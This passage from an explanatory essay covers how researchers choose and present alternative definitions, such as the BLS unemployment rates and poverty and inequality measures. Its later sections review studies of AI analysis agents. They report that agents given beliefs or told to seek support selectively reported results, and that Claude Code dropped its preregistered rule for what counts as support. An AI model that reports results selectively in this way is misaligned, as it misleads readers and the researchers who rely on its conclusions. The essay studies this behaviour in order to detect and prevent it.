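| U-4 | Unemployed people looking for full-time work | They are more likely to have a household to support | 6.5% |
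| U-5 | All unemployed people (the official rate) | Everyone looking for work counts equally | 6.8% |
| U-6 | Full-time jobseekers, half of part-time jobseekers, and half of those working part time involuntarily | Someone short of hours is partly unemployed | 9.3% |
| U-7 | The same, plus discouraged workers | People who stopped looking because they think there are no jobs should count too | 10.2% |

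The highest rate is more than four times the lowest, though all seven come from the same survey.

The last two, U-6 and U-7, are the most complicated. In an invented labor force of 1,000 people, 200 belong to the part-time labor force. Fifty people are looking for full-time work, 20 are looking for part-time work, and 40 work part time because they can't get full-time hours. The official rate is 70 out of 1,000, or 7 percent. U-6 counts all of the first group but only half of each of the other two, which gives 50 + 10 + 20 = 80. It also subtracts half the part-time labor force from the total, so the rate is 80 out of 900, or 8.9 percent. If there are also 10 discouraged workers, U-7 adds them to both numbers, which gives 90 out of 910, or 9.9 percent.

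Haugen describes the official rate as essentially free of value judgments about hardship, because it doesn't rank one unemployed person above another. That is fair if the rate is only used to count people looking for work. But Haugen also says that many people use it to gauge financial hardship. For that purpose, giving equal weight to a student who wants a weekend job and a parent who has been out of work for a year is a value judgment, just as giving them different weights would be. Shiskin's list made this easier to notice, because it presented the official rate as one of seven measures.

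### From seven rates to six

The BLS redesigned its survey in 1994, which changed some of the data behind the seven rates, so it stopped publishing them at the end of 1993. Haugen and a colleague, John Bregger, introduced a new set in 1995, and monthly publication resumed in February 1996. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A-15. Alternative measures of labor underutilization* (2026) gives these seasonally adjusted figures:

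| Rate | Who counts | May 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-1 | People unemployed for 15 weeks or longer | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| U-2 | People who lost their jobs or finished temporary ones | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| U-3 | All unemployed people (the official rate) | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| U-4 | U-3 plus discouraged workers | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| U-5 | U-4 plus everyone else marginally attached to the labor force | 5.1% | 5.3% |
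| U-6 | U-5 plus everyone working part time involuntarily | 7.8% | 8.1% |

Marginally attached people want a job, are available and have looked in the past year, but are not looking now. Some have stopped because they can't find child care or transportation. Those who have stopped for a reason related to the job market are called discouraged workers.

The official rate has fallen since May. It was 4.1 percent in October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), and 4.0 percent in November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026).

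The new set omits the two rates that rested on a view about who supports a family, one for people aged 25 and over and one for full-time jobseekers. The BLS also dropped the half-weights, so someone who works 30 hours and wants 40 now adds as much to U-6 as someone with no job. It tightened its definition of discouraged workers too. Before 1994, they only had to want a job and give a job-market reason for not looking. They now also need to have looked in the past year and be available for work, and this cut their number by about half.

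The titles also changed. "Value judgments" was already gone by December 1993, and the heading described the rates only as using "varying definitions of unemployment and the labor force". The 1995 version replaced "unemployment" with "labor resource underutilization" because some people in the broader rates have jobs or aren't looking for one. Haugen calls this distinction subtle but important.

The new title is more accurate in one respect, but it also implies that some critics are wrong to count people who want work and can't find enough of it as unemployed. Shiskin's title presented U-7 as a rival definition of unemployment, whereas the new one presents only U-3 as a measure of unemployment and U-6 as a measure of something else. Haugen does not explain why "value judgments" was dropped, and a reader who sees only the current table can't tell that anyone ever thought value judgments were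 involved.

Reusing the old labels for new definitions was a mistake. "U-3" has meant unemployed heads of household, unemployed people aged 25 and over, and the official rate. "U-6" averaged 9.3 percent in 1993 and stood at 11.8 percent in January 1994 under the new definition. Anyone who joined the two series would see a jump of 2.5 points, although the official rate was slightly lower that month than its 1993 average. A short description such as "out of work 15 weeks or longer" is harder to misuse than a code, and authors who change a definition should give it a new name.

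The official rate also moved from fifth of seven to third of six. In 1993 it was a little above the midpoint between the lowest and highest rates (6.8 percent, against a midpoint of 6.3), but in May 2026 it was well below the midpoint (4.3 percent, against 4.95). Part of that difference comes from changes in the economy, but a good deal probably comes from the new list, which has fewer narrow rates and a broader one at the top. The official rate could easily have seemed a fairly generous count of the unemployed to a reader in 1993, and could seem a strict one to a reader today.

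### Different levels, similar trends

Haugen found that all six current rates had followed a nearly identical track since 1994, and that the same was true of the original seven. A later Bureau of Labor Statistics review, covering 1994 to 2014, reached much the same conclusion. All six rose at the start of the 2001 recession and again at or just before the start of the 2007–2009 recession.

Its monthly figures also show how much that agreement leaves open:

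| Rate | December 2007 | October 2009 | September 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-1 | 1.6% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| U-2 | 2.5% | 6.5% | 2.9% |
| U-3 (official) | 5.0% | 10.0% | 5.9% |
| U-4 | 5.2% | 10.5% | 6.4% |
| U-5 | 5.8% | 11.4% | 7.3% |
| U-6 | 8.8% | 17.1% | 11.8% |

People could see from any of the rates that the job market got much worse and then partly recovered. But the official rate doubled, while long-term unemployment (U-1) rose to three and a half times its starting level. By September 2014 the official rate was 18 percent above its starting point and U-1 was 75 percent above. Someone who thinks unemployment matters mainly when it lasts would have called the recession much worse, and the recovery much weaker, than someone who relied on the official rate.

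The agreement on direction is also less impressive because the rates count many of the same people. Everyone in U-1 and U-2 is also in U-3, and everyone in U-3 is also in U-4, U-5 and U-6. In September 2014, the officially unemployed (U-3) made up about half of the people counted in U-6. Income-based definitions of child poverty use different survey answers from definitions based on children's own reports, so there is less reason to expect them to move together.

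Even the unemployment rates sometimes move differently over shorter periods. Between May 2025 and May 2026, the official rate stayed at 4.3 percent, while U-1 and U-6 each rose by 0.3 percentage points. These changes are small, and rounding could account for up to 0.1 points of each, but U-1 still rose by about a fifth of its starting level.

The official unemployment rate fell from 4.5 to 4.0 percent in a year, but Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, points out that almost all of the decline was among people who had been out of work for 14 weeks or less. The number out of work for longer, the group Shiskin's first rate was meant to pick out, had not changed. The same data can therefore support an optimistic account based on the official rate or a pessimistic one based on long-term unemployment.

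Comparisons between countries depended more on the definition. In studies from the 1990s, Japan and Sweden had the lowest unemployment rates by the usual definition, but their rates rose by far the most when the BLS added discouraged workers and people working part time involuntarily. So a government that wanted to learn from the countries with the least unemployment would have needed the broader rates to know how far ahead they were. The 1994 revision made such comparisons harder, because other countries don't use the new American definition of discouraged workers. When Haugen wrote, only Japan had comparable figures for the new broader rates.

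Authors should check separately whether their definitions agree on the level, the direction of change, the size of the change, and the comparison between groups or countries, because a set can easily agree on one of these and disagree on the rest. They should then state the specific agreement, as in "Unemployment rose on all six definitions, by between 4 and 8 percentage points", because "The result is robust to the definition of unemployment" is too vague to be useful.

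### Which rates people use

Haugen writes that in the two decades after 1976, interest in the seven published rates was largely confined to U-7, the broadest and highest. Even U-7 got limited news coverage, most of it when unemployment was rising, as in the recessions of the early 1980s and, to a lesser extent, 1990–91.

This pattern seems to have lasted. In June 2026 the Center for American Progress (2026), a liberal policy group, used the alternative rates to argue that weakness continued despite the good headline numbers for May. That use is legitimate, and the figures above support the argument to some extent. But few people seem to use an alternative rate to argue that the headline is too gloomy, although U-1 and U-2 have always been available for this.

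Most people don't look at the alternatives. Forward Analytics (2026) says people focus on the headline rate largely because it is the government's single official definition. The BLS table labels U-3 the "official unemployment rate" and calls the whole set "alternative measures". With labels like these, most readers will rely almost entirely on the headline figure, so authors can't excuse a poor choice of headline by pointing to the table underneath.

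The BLS has reasonable grounds for its headline. Several reviews of the official definition since 1940, inside and outside the government, have led to only minor changes, and Haugen says that many people still see it as the most objective indicator of the business cycle. Keeping the same headline for decades also lets people follow a trend. Schroeder would instead have the headline follow the public's values. Consistency and public values could conflict if most Americans came to think that people who want full-time work and can't get it are unemployed. The BLS would then have to choose between a number that matches what people mean by unemployment and one they can compare with 1950. It could publish both for a few years before switching.

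A label needs to include both what a figure counts and what it is a share of. Berger describes pessimistic posts about the November report, in which 28 percent of unemployed people had been looking for work for at least 27 weeks, the highest share since 2021. According to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026), that was about 1.9 million of 6.9 million unemployed people. A year earlier, 7.8 million people were unemployed, and the same 1.9 million would have been 24 percent of them. So the share can rise when short-term unemployment falls, even if nobody's situation gets worse. U-1 avoids this problem because its denominator is the whole labor force.

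### Middle options and groupings

Even readers who look at the whole list may react to how the author arranged it. Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied two effects that could matter here.

The compromise effect is the tendency for an option to become more popular when it is in the middle. In a 1992 experiment, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky asked 106 people to choose between two Minolta cameras, one costing about $170 and the other about $240. They split evenly. Another 115 people could also choose a third camera at about $470. Of these, 57 percent chose the $240 camera, 22 percent the cheapest and 21 percent the most expensive. Among people who chose one of the two original cameras, the share preferring the $240 one rose from 50 to 72 percent.

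An author could do the same with definitions. In the child poverty example, suppose poverty fell by 4 points under definition A (income below 60 percent of the median), fell by 2 under C (the basket of goods) and rose by 1 under E (children's own reports). C gives the middle figure. If the author replaces E with the silly definition based on holidays abroad, under which poverty fell by 7 points, A gives the middle figure. A reader who always trusts the middle figure would then think poverty fell by 4 points instead of 2. People already quote the middle of official ranges, as they did with the US social cost of carbon.

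Partition dependence means that people's judgments change with how someone divides up the possibilities. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a list of reasons why a car might fail to start, ending with "all other problems", and asked how often each was to blame. People who saw the full list assigned about 8 percent of failures to the last category. Another group saw a list with several causes removed. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to about 47 percent, but this group put it at about 14 percent. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich later found that people lean toward giving every listed possibility an equal share. People thought Sunday was more likely to be the hottest day of the week when the wording suggested two possibilities (Sunday is hottest or it isn't) than when it suggested seven.

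The second effect carries over only if readers count each row of a table equally as evidence of the right figure, as some probably do, because a definition isn't a possibility that might turn out to be true. Shiskin's list had four rates below the official one and two above it, and the current list has two below and three above. Such readers would have thought in 1993 that the official rate was rather high, and would now think it is rather low.

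None of these experiments used scientific results. People may treat a poverty rate differently from a camera, particularly if they already have a firm idea of what poverty is. Researchers could easily test this by giving randomly chosen readers the same study with different sets of alternatives and asking each reader what happened to child poverty. Until someone does, the effects are a reason to take simple precautions. Authors can say that the middle result has no special status and group related definitions under one heading, so that readers don't mistake two income lines for independent evidence.

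There should also be a reason for the order. Sorting by size, as Shiskin did, is simple and hard to manipulate, but it creates a visible middle, and the ranking can change over time. U-1 was lower than U-2 for most of its history, then rose above it in several months after the 2007–2009 recession. A regular series should keep one order, even when the numbers are out of sequence. For a single study, it may be better to order definitions by what they measure, for example income first, then goods, then people's own reports.

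### What climate negotiators ask for

There is little evidence from people who use sets of results. In *Science-policy* (2025), Pedersen, Gomes and colleagues surveyed the officials who coordinate their countries' work under the UN climate convention. They asked about emission scenarios like those the IPCC collects. Of 278 officials, 57 responded, and 17 of those did not finish. High-income countries were overrepresented. The survey took place before the IPCC published its Sixth Assessment Report, and on average the officials rated the main scenarios prepared for that report as slightly less relevant to policy than two older sets. Pedersen and colleagues think this may be due to the timing or to the newer scenarios' greater complexity.

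Seventy-seven percent of the officials favored simpler communication, but nearly half asked for specific extra detail, most often about their own country. One official from an EU country said the country had based its national plans on scenarios published in 2000 because the data for the newer ones were too complex.

They were also divided over whether a set of scenarios should include a "best guess". Among officials who knew the scenarios well, those from poorer countries, especially the least developed ones, thought this would be very useful, while those from rich countries were much less interested. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that rich countries have more technical support and computing power. Officials from poorer countries often said they lacked the staff to process complicated data.

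A set of definitions has no best guess in this sense, because no definition is the most probable one. The nearest equivalent is the headline result. If the survey's findings apply here, readers with the least expert help will depend on the headline most. That is a strong argument against giving people a list of definitions and telling them to choose, even though this looks like the most neutral option. It also makes a badly chosen headline more harmful, since these readers are the least able to correct for it.

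The two requests conflict less if they apply to different parts of a report. A summary can give three or four results in ordinary language, and an appendix or database can give the detail by country, region or group. The names should match, so that someone who reads "children who go without necessities" in the summary can find the same phrase in the appendix.

### Four pathways side by side

A German research project tested something close to the mapmaker model, in which experts lay out several routes and the public debates them. Martin Kowarsch, who helped develop the model, was one of the organizers. *Views of Citizens on Four Future Pathways of the Transport Transition* (Blum, Treichel and Kowarsch, 2023) describes how 54 randomly selected citizens spent two days in Würzburg in November 2021 discussing four ways to cut emissions from transportation. One relied on regulation, one on digital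 and other new technology, one on a high carbon price, and one on "new mobility", meaning more public transit, cycling and walking and fewer cars.

Before and after the conference, participants rated each pathway separately and then chose the one closest to their own views. These are the results afterward, for the 45 people who completed both surveys:

| Pathway | Rated positively on its own | Chosen as favorite |
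|---|---|---|
| New mobility | 96% | 47% |
| Digitization and technologies | 89% | 11% |
| Regulation | 84% | 18% |
| High carbon price | 76% | 9% |
| None of them | – | 16% |

A newspaper could truthfully report that three quarters of participants supported a high carbon price, or that fewer than one in ten did. The first figure comes from judging that pathway by itself and the second from comparing it with the others. The technology pathway ranked above regulation in the separate ratings but below it in the comparison.

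The same thing might happen with definitions. Readers may accept each of four definitions of poverty when they see it alone, yet clearly prefer one when they see all four together. Asking which definitions they *accept* may therefore lead to a different headline than asking which they *prefer*. Acceptance is a sensible test for including a definition in the list, but choosing the headline requires a comparison because only one definition can go there.

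About two thirds of the participants wanted a combination of pathways, and the most popular combination was all four. Authors can't usefully average results under different definitions, but they can report several results and let readers decide which policies to support. Readers may choose more than one, since governments can combine policies such as a carbon price and better trains.

Participants at every table also complained that three of the four pathways concentrated too much on private cars, and some suggested renaming the technology pathway "Technology & Innovation". Before publishing, authors could ask a few people who favor each definition whether its label is fair. Supporters of definition E, for instance, might object to "subjective poverty" and prefer "children who say they are poor".

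The conference did not test the compromise effect, because everyone saw the same four pathways and they had no natural order from low to high. The group also did not represent Germany well, as 56 percent of participants had a university degree, compared with 18 percent of the population. But even these well-educated volunteers, who had moderators, researchers to question and a special app, wanted more time with the material, and just under half changed their favorite along the way, so four options may already be a lot for someone skimming an abstract.

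### Telling readers that values are involved

Shiskin stated in his title that the seven rates reflected value judgments. Authors may worry that such labels make their work look biased. A 2017 experiment by Kevin Elliott and colleagues gave some support to this worry, and *Values disclosures and trust in science* (Hicks and Lobato, 2022) repeated the experiment with a larger sample.

Researchers showed 988 US adults a slide from a talk by a fictional scientist, Dr. Riley Spence, about BPA, a chemical found in many consumer products. On the slide, Spence concluded either that BPA harms people or that it doesn't. In some versions, Spence also said that public health should be a top national priority. In others, Spence said that economic growth should be, and the rest included no statement of values. Participants then rated Spence's trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 7.

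By Hicks and Lobato's calculation, disclosing a value lowered the rating by 0.52 points in the original experiment. In the repeat, the drop was 0.12 points, which could easily be chance (95 percent confidence interval: −0.28 to +0.04). They suggest that the pandemic may have gotten people used to scientists talking about the importance of public health.

Two other things had larger effects. Participants trusted Spence about 1 point less if the slide said BPA was harmless. Participants who saw a value trusted Spence about 0.6 points more if it was public health instead of economic growth, and this seemed to hold whatever their own priorities were. Hicks and Lobato found no clear sign that people trust scientists more for sharing their values.

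So admitting to a value judgment may do little or no harm, but that probably depends on the value and may also depend on the topic. BPA is not a very political subject, and Hicks and Lobato warn that disclosure could do more damage in a field like climate science. Their sample had more than twice as many liberals as conservatives.

The experiment also tested one scientist with one conclusion, not a list of results under several definitions. Readers who see "I think public health should come first, and BPA is harmful" may suspect that the scientist's values produced the conclusion. An author who writes "poverty fell if it means low income and did not change if it means going without necessities" discloses that values matter without taking a side. That seems less likely to reduce trust, though the experiment did not test anything like it.

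### Four ways to present the results

Suppose the poverty researchers have settled on A, C, D and E, which show a fall of 4 points, a fall of 2, no change and a rise of 1. They could present them in at least four ways:

| Format | What the summary would say | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline with alternatives | "Child poverty fell by 4 points, measured by income." Other results follow. | Easy to remember and to compare over time | Readers stop after the first number |
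| Equal columns | All four results, in the same type size | No definition looks official | Journalists choose the headline themselves |
| Range | "Child poverty changed by between −4 and +1 points." | Very short | Readers can't tell which definition gives which result |
| Reader-set definition | A web page where people choose what poverty means | Serves people with unusual views | Needs time and skill, and many will keep the default |

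A range is the weakest of these when it appears alone. The researchers know the result under each definition fairly well, but a range looks like a margin of error, so readers may conclude that the researchers don't know what happened to poverty and that the truth is probably around −1.5. If there is only room for a range, the author should at least name the definitions at its ends, as in "from a fall of 4 points in low income to a rise of 1 in children who say they are poor".

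Letting readers set the definition works well as an extra. The OECD's Better Life Index does this with sliders, and people can now ask a language model to rerun a published analysis with a different definition. But whoever builds the page still decides which definitions it offers and which appears first. Officials who struggle to process scenario data are also unlikely to get much from this option.

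That leaves the first two formats for most summaries, and the results can help decide between them. If the definitions agree on the direction, as the unemployment rates usually do, a single headline figure does little harm. The author can say that the other definitions show the same direction and put their levels in a table. If the definitions disagree on the direction, a single headline figure misleads everyone who stops reading there, so the headline has to include the disagreement, whichever definition the author prefers.

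Equal columns are better when two definitions have about equally good claims to the headline, for instance because the public is evenly split between them. One definition still has to come first, but the author can choose the order by lot, or by a rule fixed before anyone knows the results, and tell readers how it was chosen.

The poverty researchers' results differ in direction, so their abstract might read: "One year after the benefit began, the share of children in low-income families had fallen by 4 percentage points. The share going without necessities had not changed, and slightly more children said they were poor." This wording covers three of the four definitions in two sentences and calls none of them "poverty". The result for the fourth, the basket of goods, can go in the first table.

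## When an AI system picks the definitions

The poverty researchers could hand nearly all of this work to an AI system, which could suggest definitions, write the code, calculate the results and draft the abstract. The cost of calculation hardly matters anymore. In one experiment described below, each analysis cost about 1.6 cents.

The other steps are harder to check. If one system proposes the candidates, picks among them and writes the summary, there is no record of the definitions it never proposed. A hundred research groups that use the same model may also get much the same definition, when they would probably have chosen different ones themselves. An author who later takes definitions from published work could mistake this similarity for a consensus.

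### Many agents, one dataset

Several teams have given many AI agents the same data and the same question to see how far their answers differ.

| Experiment | Runs | Could agents choose what to measure? | Effect of the model or its instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertran and colleagues | 4,946 | Mostly not | Support for a hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 points between the most skeptical and most confirmation-seeking instructions |
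| Gao and Xiao | 150, plus 35 from a second company's models | Yes | Different models preferred different measures |
| Miao and colleagues | 160 | Yes | Agents with opposite beliefs reported different, often opposing, results |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | 120 | Yes | A stated belief changed little, but an order to look for support changed one agent's conclusions |

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents analyze three datasets, including one on whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. They decided in advance what quantity the agents would estimate, so the agents mostly varied their methods, such as which other factors to control for. An AI auditor rejected a third of the runs as invalid. Even among the rest, agents analyzing a survey about television news disagreed about the direction of the effect.

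Gao and Xiao let their AI agents choose the measure. The 150 agents ran on two of Anthropic's models and tested six hypotheses about trading in a large stock fund, including whether trading volume had changed between 2015 and 2024. Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it grew by about 6.1 percent a year, while agents that counted shares found that it fell by about 4.6 percent a year. Both findings can be right because the share price rose. The choice between dollars and shares explained 95 percent of the variance in the agents' answers.

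An agent's choice of measure depended a lot on its model. Only 60 of the 150 agents running on Anthropic's models counted shares, compared with 34 of the 35 running on OpenAI's. A researcher who used only the OpenAI agents would have seen near-perfect agreement and might have concluded that the choice of measure didn't matter. On another hypothesis, 87 percent of the agents running on Anthropic's Sonnet model used one type of measure, while every agent running on its Opus model used another.

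Gao and Xiao suggest that a mix of models may give more variety than repeated runs of one. That seems right, but different models can also miss the same approaches. All 150 agents fitted a trend line, while 58 percent of the human teams in an earlier study used an approach that no agent tried. The agents' instructions may have encouraged this.

Showing the agents good examples did not help them choose. After reading the five top-rated reports, 87 percent of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68 percent of the agents that had used shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao found no analytical reason for these switches.

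Choosing between dollars and shares is more a choice of which quantity to measure than a value judgment, so this is only indirect evidence about value-laden definitions. But changing a definition can matter as much as changing a method. In one of the ten published studies that Gao and Xiao's system assessed, the conclusion held in 58 percent of analyses that used the study's original definition of the outcome and in 2 percent that used an alternative.

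### Beliefs, instructions and conclusions

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents opposing beliefs about four questions, including whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds, seeing the results as it went, and then chose one to report. The researchers told every agent to analyze the data rigorously and did not tell any agent to aim for a particular answer.

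On the immigration question, the two sides' estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points on average. Human researchers with opposing views had differed by 2.8 points on the same data. The estimates hardly differed in the first round, but the gap grew as the agents saw more results, and again when they picked one to report. This is another reason to set the selection rule before anyone sees the results.

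Part of the gap came from what the agents measured. Analyses that used the number of immigrants living in a country (the stock) tended to find that immigration reduces support for welfare, while those that used the number arriving (the flow) tended to find the opposite. Agents with pro-immigration views had about twice the odds of using flows as agents with anti-immigration views. But the choice of measure can't explain the whole gap, because a similar one remained when Miao and colleagues specified in advance which quantity to estimate.

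This would be hard to catch by reading the reports. An AI reviewer found no major errors in 137 of the 160 analyses. Human experts checked 40 of them, and 31 of those passed with a majority of their reviewers.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, got a different result on the same immigration question. They ran Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, 20 times each under three sets of instructions. Telling the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies barely changed their estimates. One possible reason for the different result is that these agents could report many estimates, while Miao's had to choose one out of 100. Alizadeh and colleagues also used newer models, and they compared agents given a belief with agents given none, rather than with agents given the opposite belief.

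They then told the agents to select the results that best fit the hypothesis. The share of Claude Code's estimates that significantly supported it rose only from 19 to 26 percent, but the number of runs in which Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported jumped from 2 to 18 out of 20. For Codex, that number rose only from 3 to 5. In half of its conclusions under neutral instructions, Claude Code had quoted a rule, set in advance, for what would count as support. It did so in only 2 of 20 after the new instruction.

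So an AI system could calculate child poverty correctly under all five definitions and still write a misleading abstract. Someone needs to check the abstract separately from the numbers. Bertran and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the exact prompts they used, which would at least reveal an instruction like this one.

### Overton pluralism

Researchers who study how chatbots answer controversial questions face a similar selection problem. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues call a response Overton-pluralistic if it includes every reasonable answer in the Overton window, the range of views that people treat as reasonable in public debate. They count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. They acknowledge that the window may be hard to define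 in practice.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, let members of the public define Overton pluralism. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, roughly matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person gave their own view on three of 60 questions, rated how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on other people's statements. An algorithm then grouped people who voted alike. A model covers a group's view if the group rates its answer at least 4 out of 5 on average, and the model's score is the share of views it covers.

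On gun control, for example, the algorithm found six views. An answer that covered only support for stricter laws (held by 61 percent of participants) and one mixed position (5 percent) would score 2/6, or 0.33. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also calculate a weighted score, which weights each view by the number of people who hold it. The same answer would score about 0.66 on that measure.

The eight models averaged 0.39 out of 1, ranging from 0.35 for Google's Gemma 3-27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models covered it would raise the score to only 0.69. On the weighted version, answers that satisfied only the largest group on each question would have scored 0.52, and seven of the eight models scored lower. This may be because people who share a view still disagree about whether an answer represents it.

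These models all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and the benchmark doesn't seem to have human ratings for the models people use now. Poole-Dayan and colleagues built an automated version in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicts the ratings. They tested it only on the 15 political questions, replacing one model's human ratings at a time with predictions. The resulting rankings were usually close to the human ones, but the predictions raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 0.23, the second lowest of the eight, to 0.33. Readers should therefore treat automated scores for newer models with some caution.

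Other benchmarks take their standard from other people. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, compare models' answers with what people wrote in open discussions, and found that models covered fewer views once a user had revealed his or her own. *DOCKET* (2026) uses public comments on proposed US regulations, so its standard comes from people who knew about a proposal and took the time to respond. It also uses a language model to decide when two arguments are the same. About a dozen comments on a proposal typically produce 78 ways of framing the issue, which the model merges into about 25.

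A high coverage score doesn't show that an answer is good. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can raise its coverage by adding views nobody holds, and proposes also measuring validity, the share of the model's views that people support. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) notes that including one group's view can make another group like the answer less, and that longer answers are harder to read. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) objects that this kind of scoring often favors a one-sided answer over one that presents several views.

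### Opinions are not definitions

A model that does well on these benchmarks could still be bad at choosing definitions. Suppose two people both think inequality is too high, but one means income and the other means wealth. They would vote the same way on most statements, so a benchmark could easily put them in one group. A model could cover every opinion about whether inequality is a problem while using only one measure of it.

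Conversely, a statistics office could publish inequality figures under six definitions without covering any of the public's opinions about taxes. People are also unlikely to mention a technical definition in a short written answer, even if they would care about its result once they saw it.

Some of the findings probably apply to definitions too. If models leave out opinions when they know what a user believes, they may well leave out definitions for the same reason. The two measures also apply. If researchers and the people affected hold four definitions of poverty, and an AI system lists eight candidates that include three of them, its coverage is 3/4 and its validity is 3/8. Coverage matters more than validity when collecting candidates, but less in the final list.

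### What developers ask of their models

AI companies publish rules for how their models should handle disputed subjects. Anthropic wants its Claude models to represent multiple perspectives where people lack "empirical or moral consensus", to prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones, and to describe each side's views in a way that side would recognize. Anthropic's published constitution is its final authority on how Claude should behave, but the company warns that Claude may not always live up to it.

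OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for model behavior. One of the spec's headings, reproduced in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, is "Assume an objective point of view". According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, the spec prohibits steering users by selectively emphasizing or omitting key perspectives. On climate policy, for instance, a model should give both economic and environmental arguments.

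These rules would forbid an obviously slanted list of definitions. But they don't settle which perspectives are "key", how many to include or whose opinion decides. A model could follow them and still report two income-based measures of poverty while leaving out what children say. Neutral wording doesn't help either, because "income inequality" and "wealth inequality" are both neutral terms but may give opposite answers.

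The rules also depend on the model detecting a dispute. It may miss the one in "Did inequality rise?", which looks like a question with one factual answer, unlike "Should the government reduce inequality?", which obviously calls for several perspectives.

### Did inequality rise?

Suppose a user gives an AI system ten years of income data and asks whether inequality rose. In this invented example, the country has five equally large groups, and everyone within a group earns the same. Adjusted for inflation, the groups' individual incomes rose from $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $100,000 to $15,000, $25,000, $35,000, $45,000 and $130,000.

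Everyone is better off. The poorest group gained 50 percent, the richest 30 percent and the groups in between 12.5 to 25 percent. Whether inequality rose depends on the definition:

| Definition | Before | After | Did inequality rise? | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest fifth's share of all income | 50% | 52% | Yes | Yes |
| Richest fifth's income divided by the poorest fifth's | 10 | 8.7 | No, it fell | Yes |
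| Gini index | 0.40 | 0.40 | No change | Yes |
| Dollar gap between richest and poorest fifths | $90,000 | $115,000 | Yes | No, lost a tie-break |
| Share of income going to the other four fifths | 50% | 48% | Yes | No, a copy of the first |
| Richest fifth's share of all wealth | – | – | Unknown | No, the data are missing |

The Gini index is half the average income gap between two people, divided by the average income. It is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one person earns everything. Here the average gap rose from $32,000 to $40,000 and the average income from $40,000 to $50,000, so the index stayed the same.

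A system that calculated only the Gini index would answer "no", and its arithmetic would be correct. If the user had complained about the rich beforehand, the system might have chosen the richest group's share instead and answered "yes".

A better answer might begin, "It depends on what you mean by inequality. The richest fifth's share of income rose from 50 to 52 percent, but the poorest fifth's income grew faster than the richest fifth's. The Gini index, which covers all incomes, did not change." A user who wants only a quick answer can stop there.

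Below that, the system should say how it chose the definitions. Here, it could explain that it considered six and had room for three, so it reported one for each conclusion the data supported (a rise, a fall and no change) and broke ties in favor of the definition that more published studies use. It should also list the three it left out, with any results it has for them. Adding the dollar gap would give a second "yes", but the answer would still depend on the definition. Wealth is different because these data don't show whether it became more concentrated.

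The system should also name the model, include the prompt, and state how many times it ran the analysis and whether another model suggested further definitions. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six models and found that repeated runs could give different results even with identical settings, so one run is not enough to show what a model usually picks.

Building this disclosure from the code is better than asking the system to recall what it did. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) uses the term "silent decision" for a choice that is in an agent's code but missing from its written report, such as dividing each household's income by the number of people in it. A standard checklist can also miss unexpected choices. Balaji and colleagues note that about a third of 1,120 choices recovered from Bertran's agents did not fit the fixed list of categories.

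### A direct test

No study seems to have directly tested how well AI systems choose which alternative definitions to report. Gao and Xiao come closest, but they looked at measures and methods together and did not ask agents to pick a short list for readers. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) covered more than 300 papers but analyzed each only once, and acknowledges that different agents might have produced a different list of choices.

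A direct test could work like this:

1. Choose about 30 questions that contain a value-laden word, such as whether poverty fell or well-being improved.
2. For each question, have researchers and the people affected draw up a list of definitions without any help from AI.
3. Ask several models to propose their own candidates, and compare these with the human list for coverage and validity.
4. Give the models the full list and ask them to report at most four definitions, many times each. Ask human researchers to do the same.
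5. Repeat step 4 with a user who states a preferred answer.
6. Repeat it again with made-up data that swap the results between definitions.

The last step would show whether a model chooses definitions for their results. Suppose the model reports definitions A, B and C when those show that poverty fell. If the new data show a fall under C, D and E instead, and the model switches to those three, the results must have influenced its choice. That influence would be fine if the researchers had told the model to cover the range of conclusions, but here it picked only the definitions that show a fall.

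The test would also measure how much relying on one model would narrow the range of definitions reported in the literature. Two random choices of three definitions from five will match one time in ten. If two runs of the same model choose the same three nine times in ten, and two researchers choose the same three only three times in ten, replacing the researchers with that model would remove a lot of variety. Running several models would help only if their choices differed.
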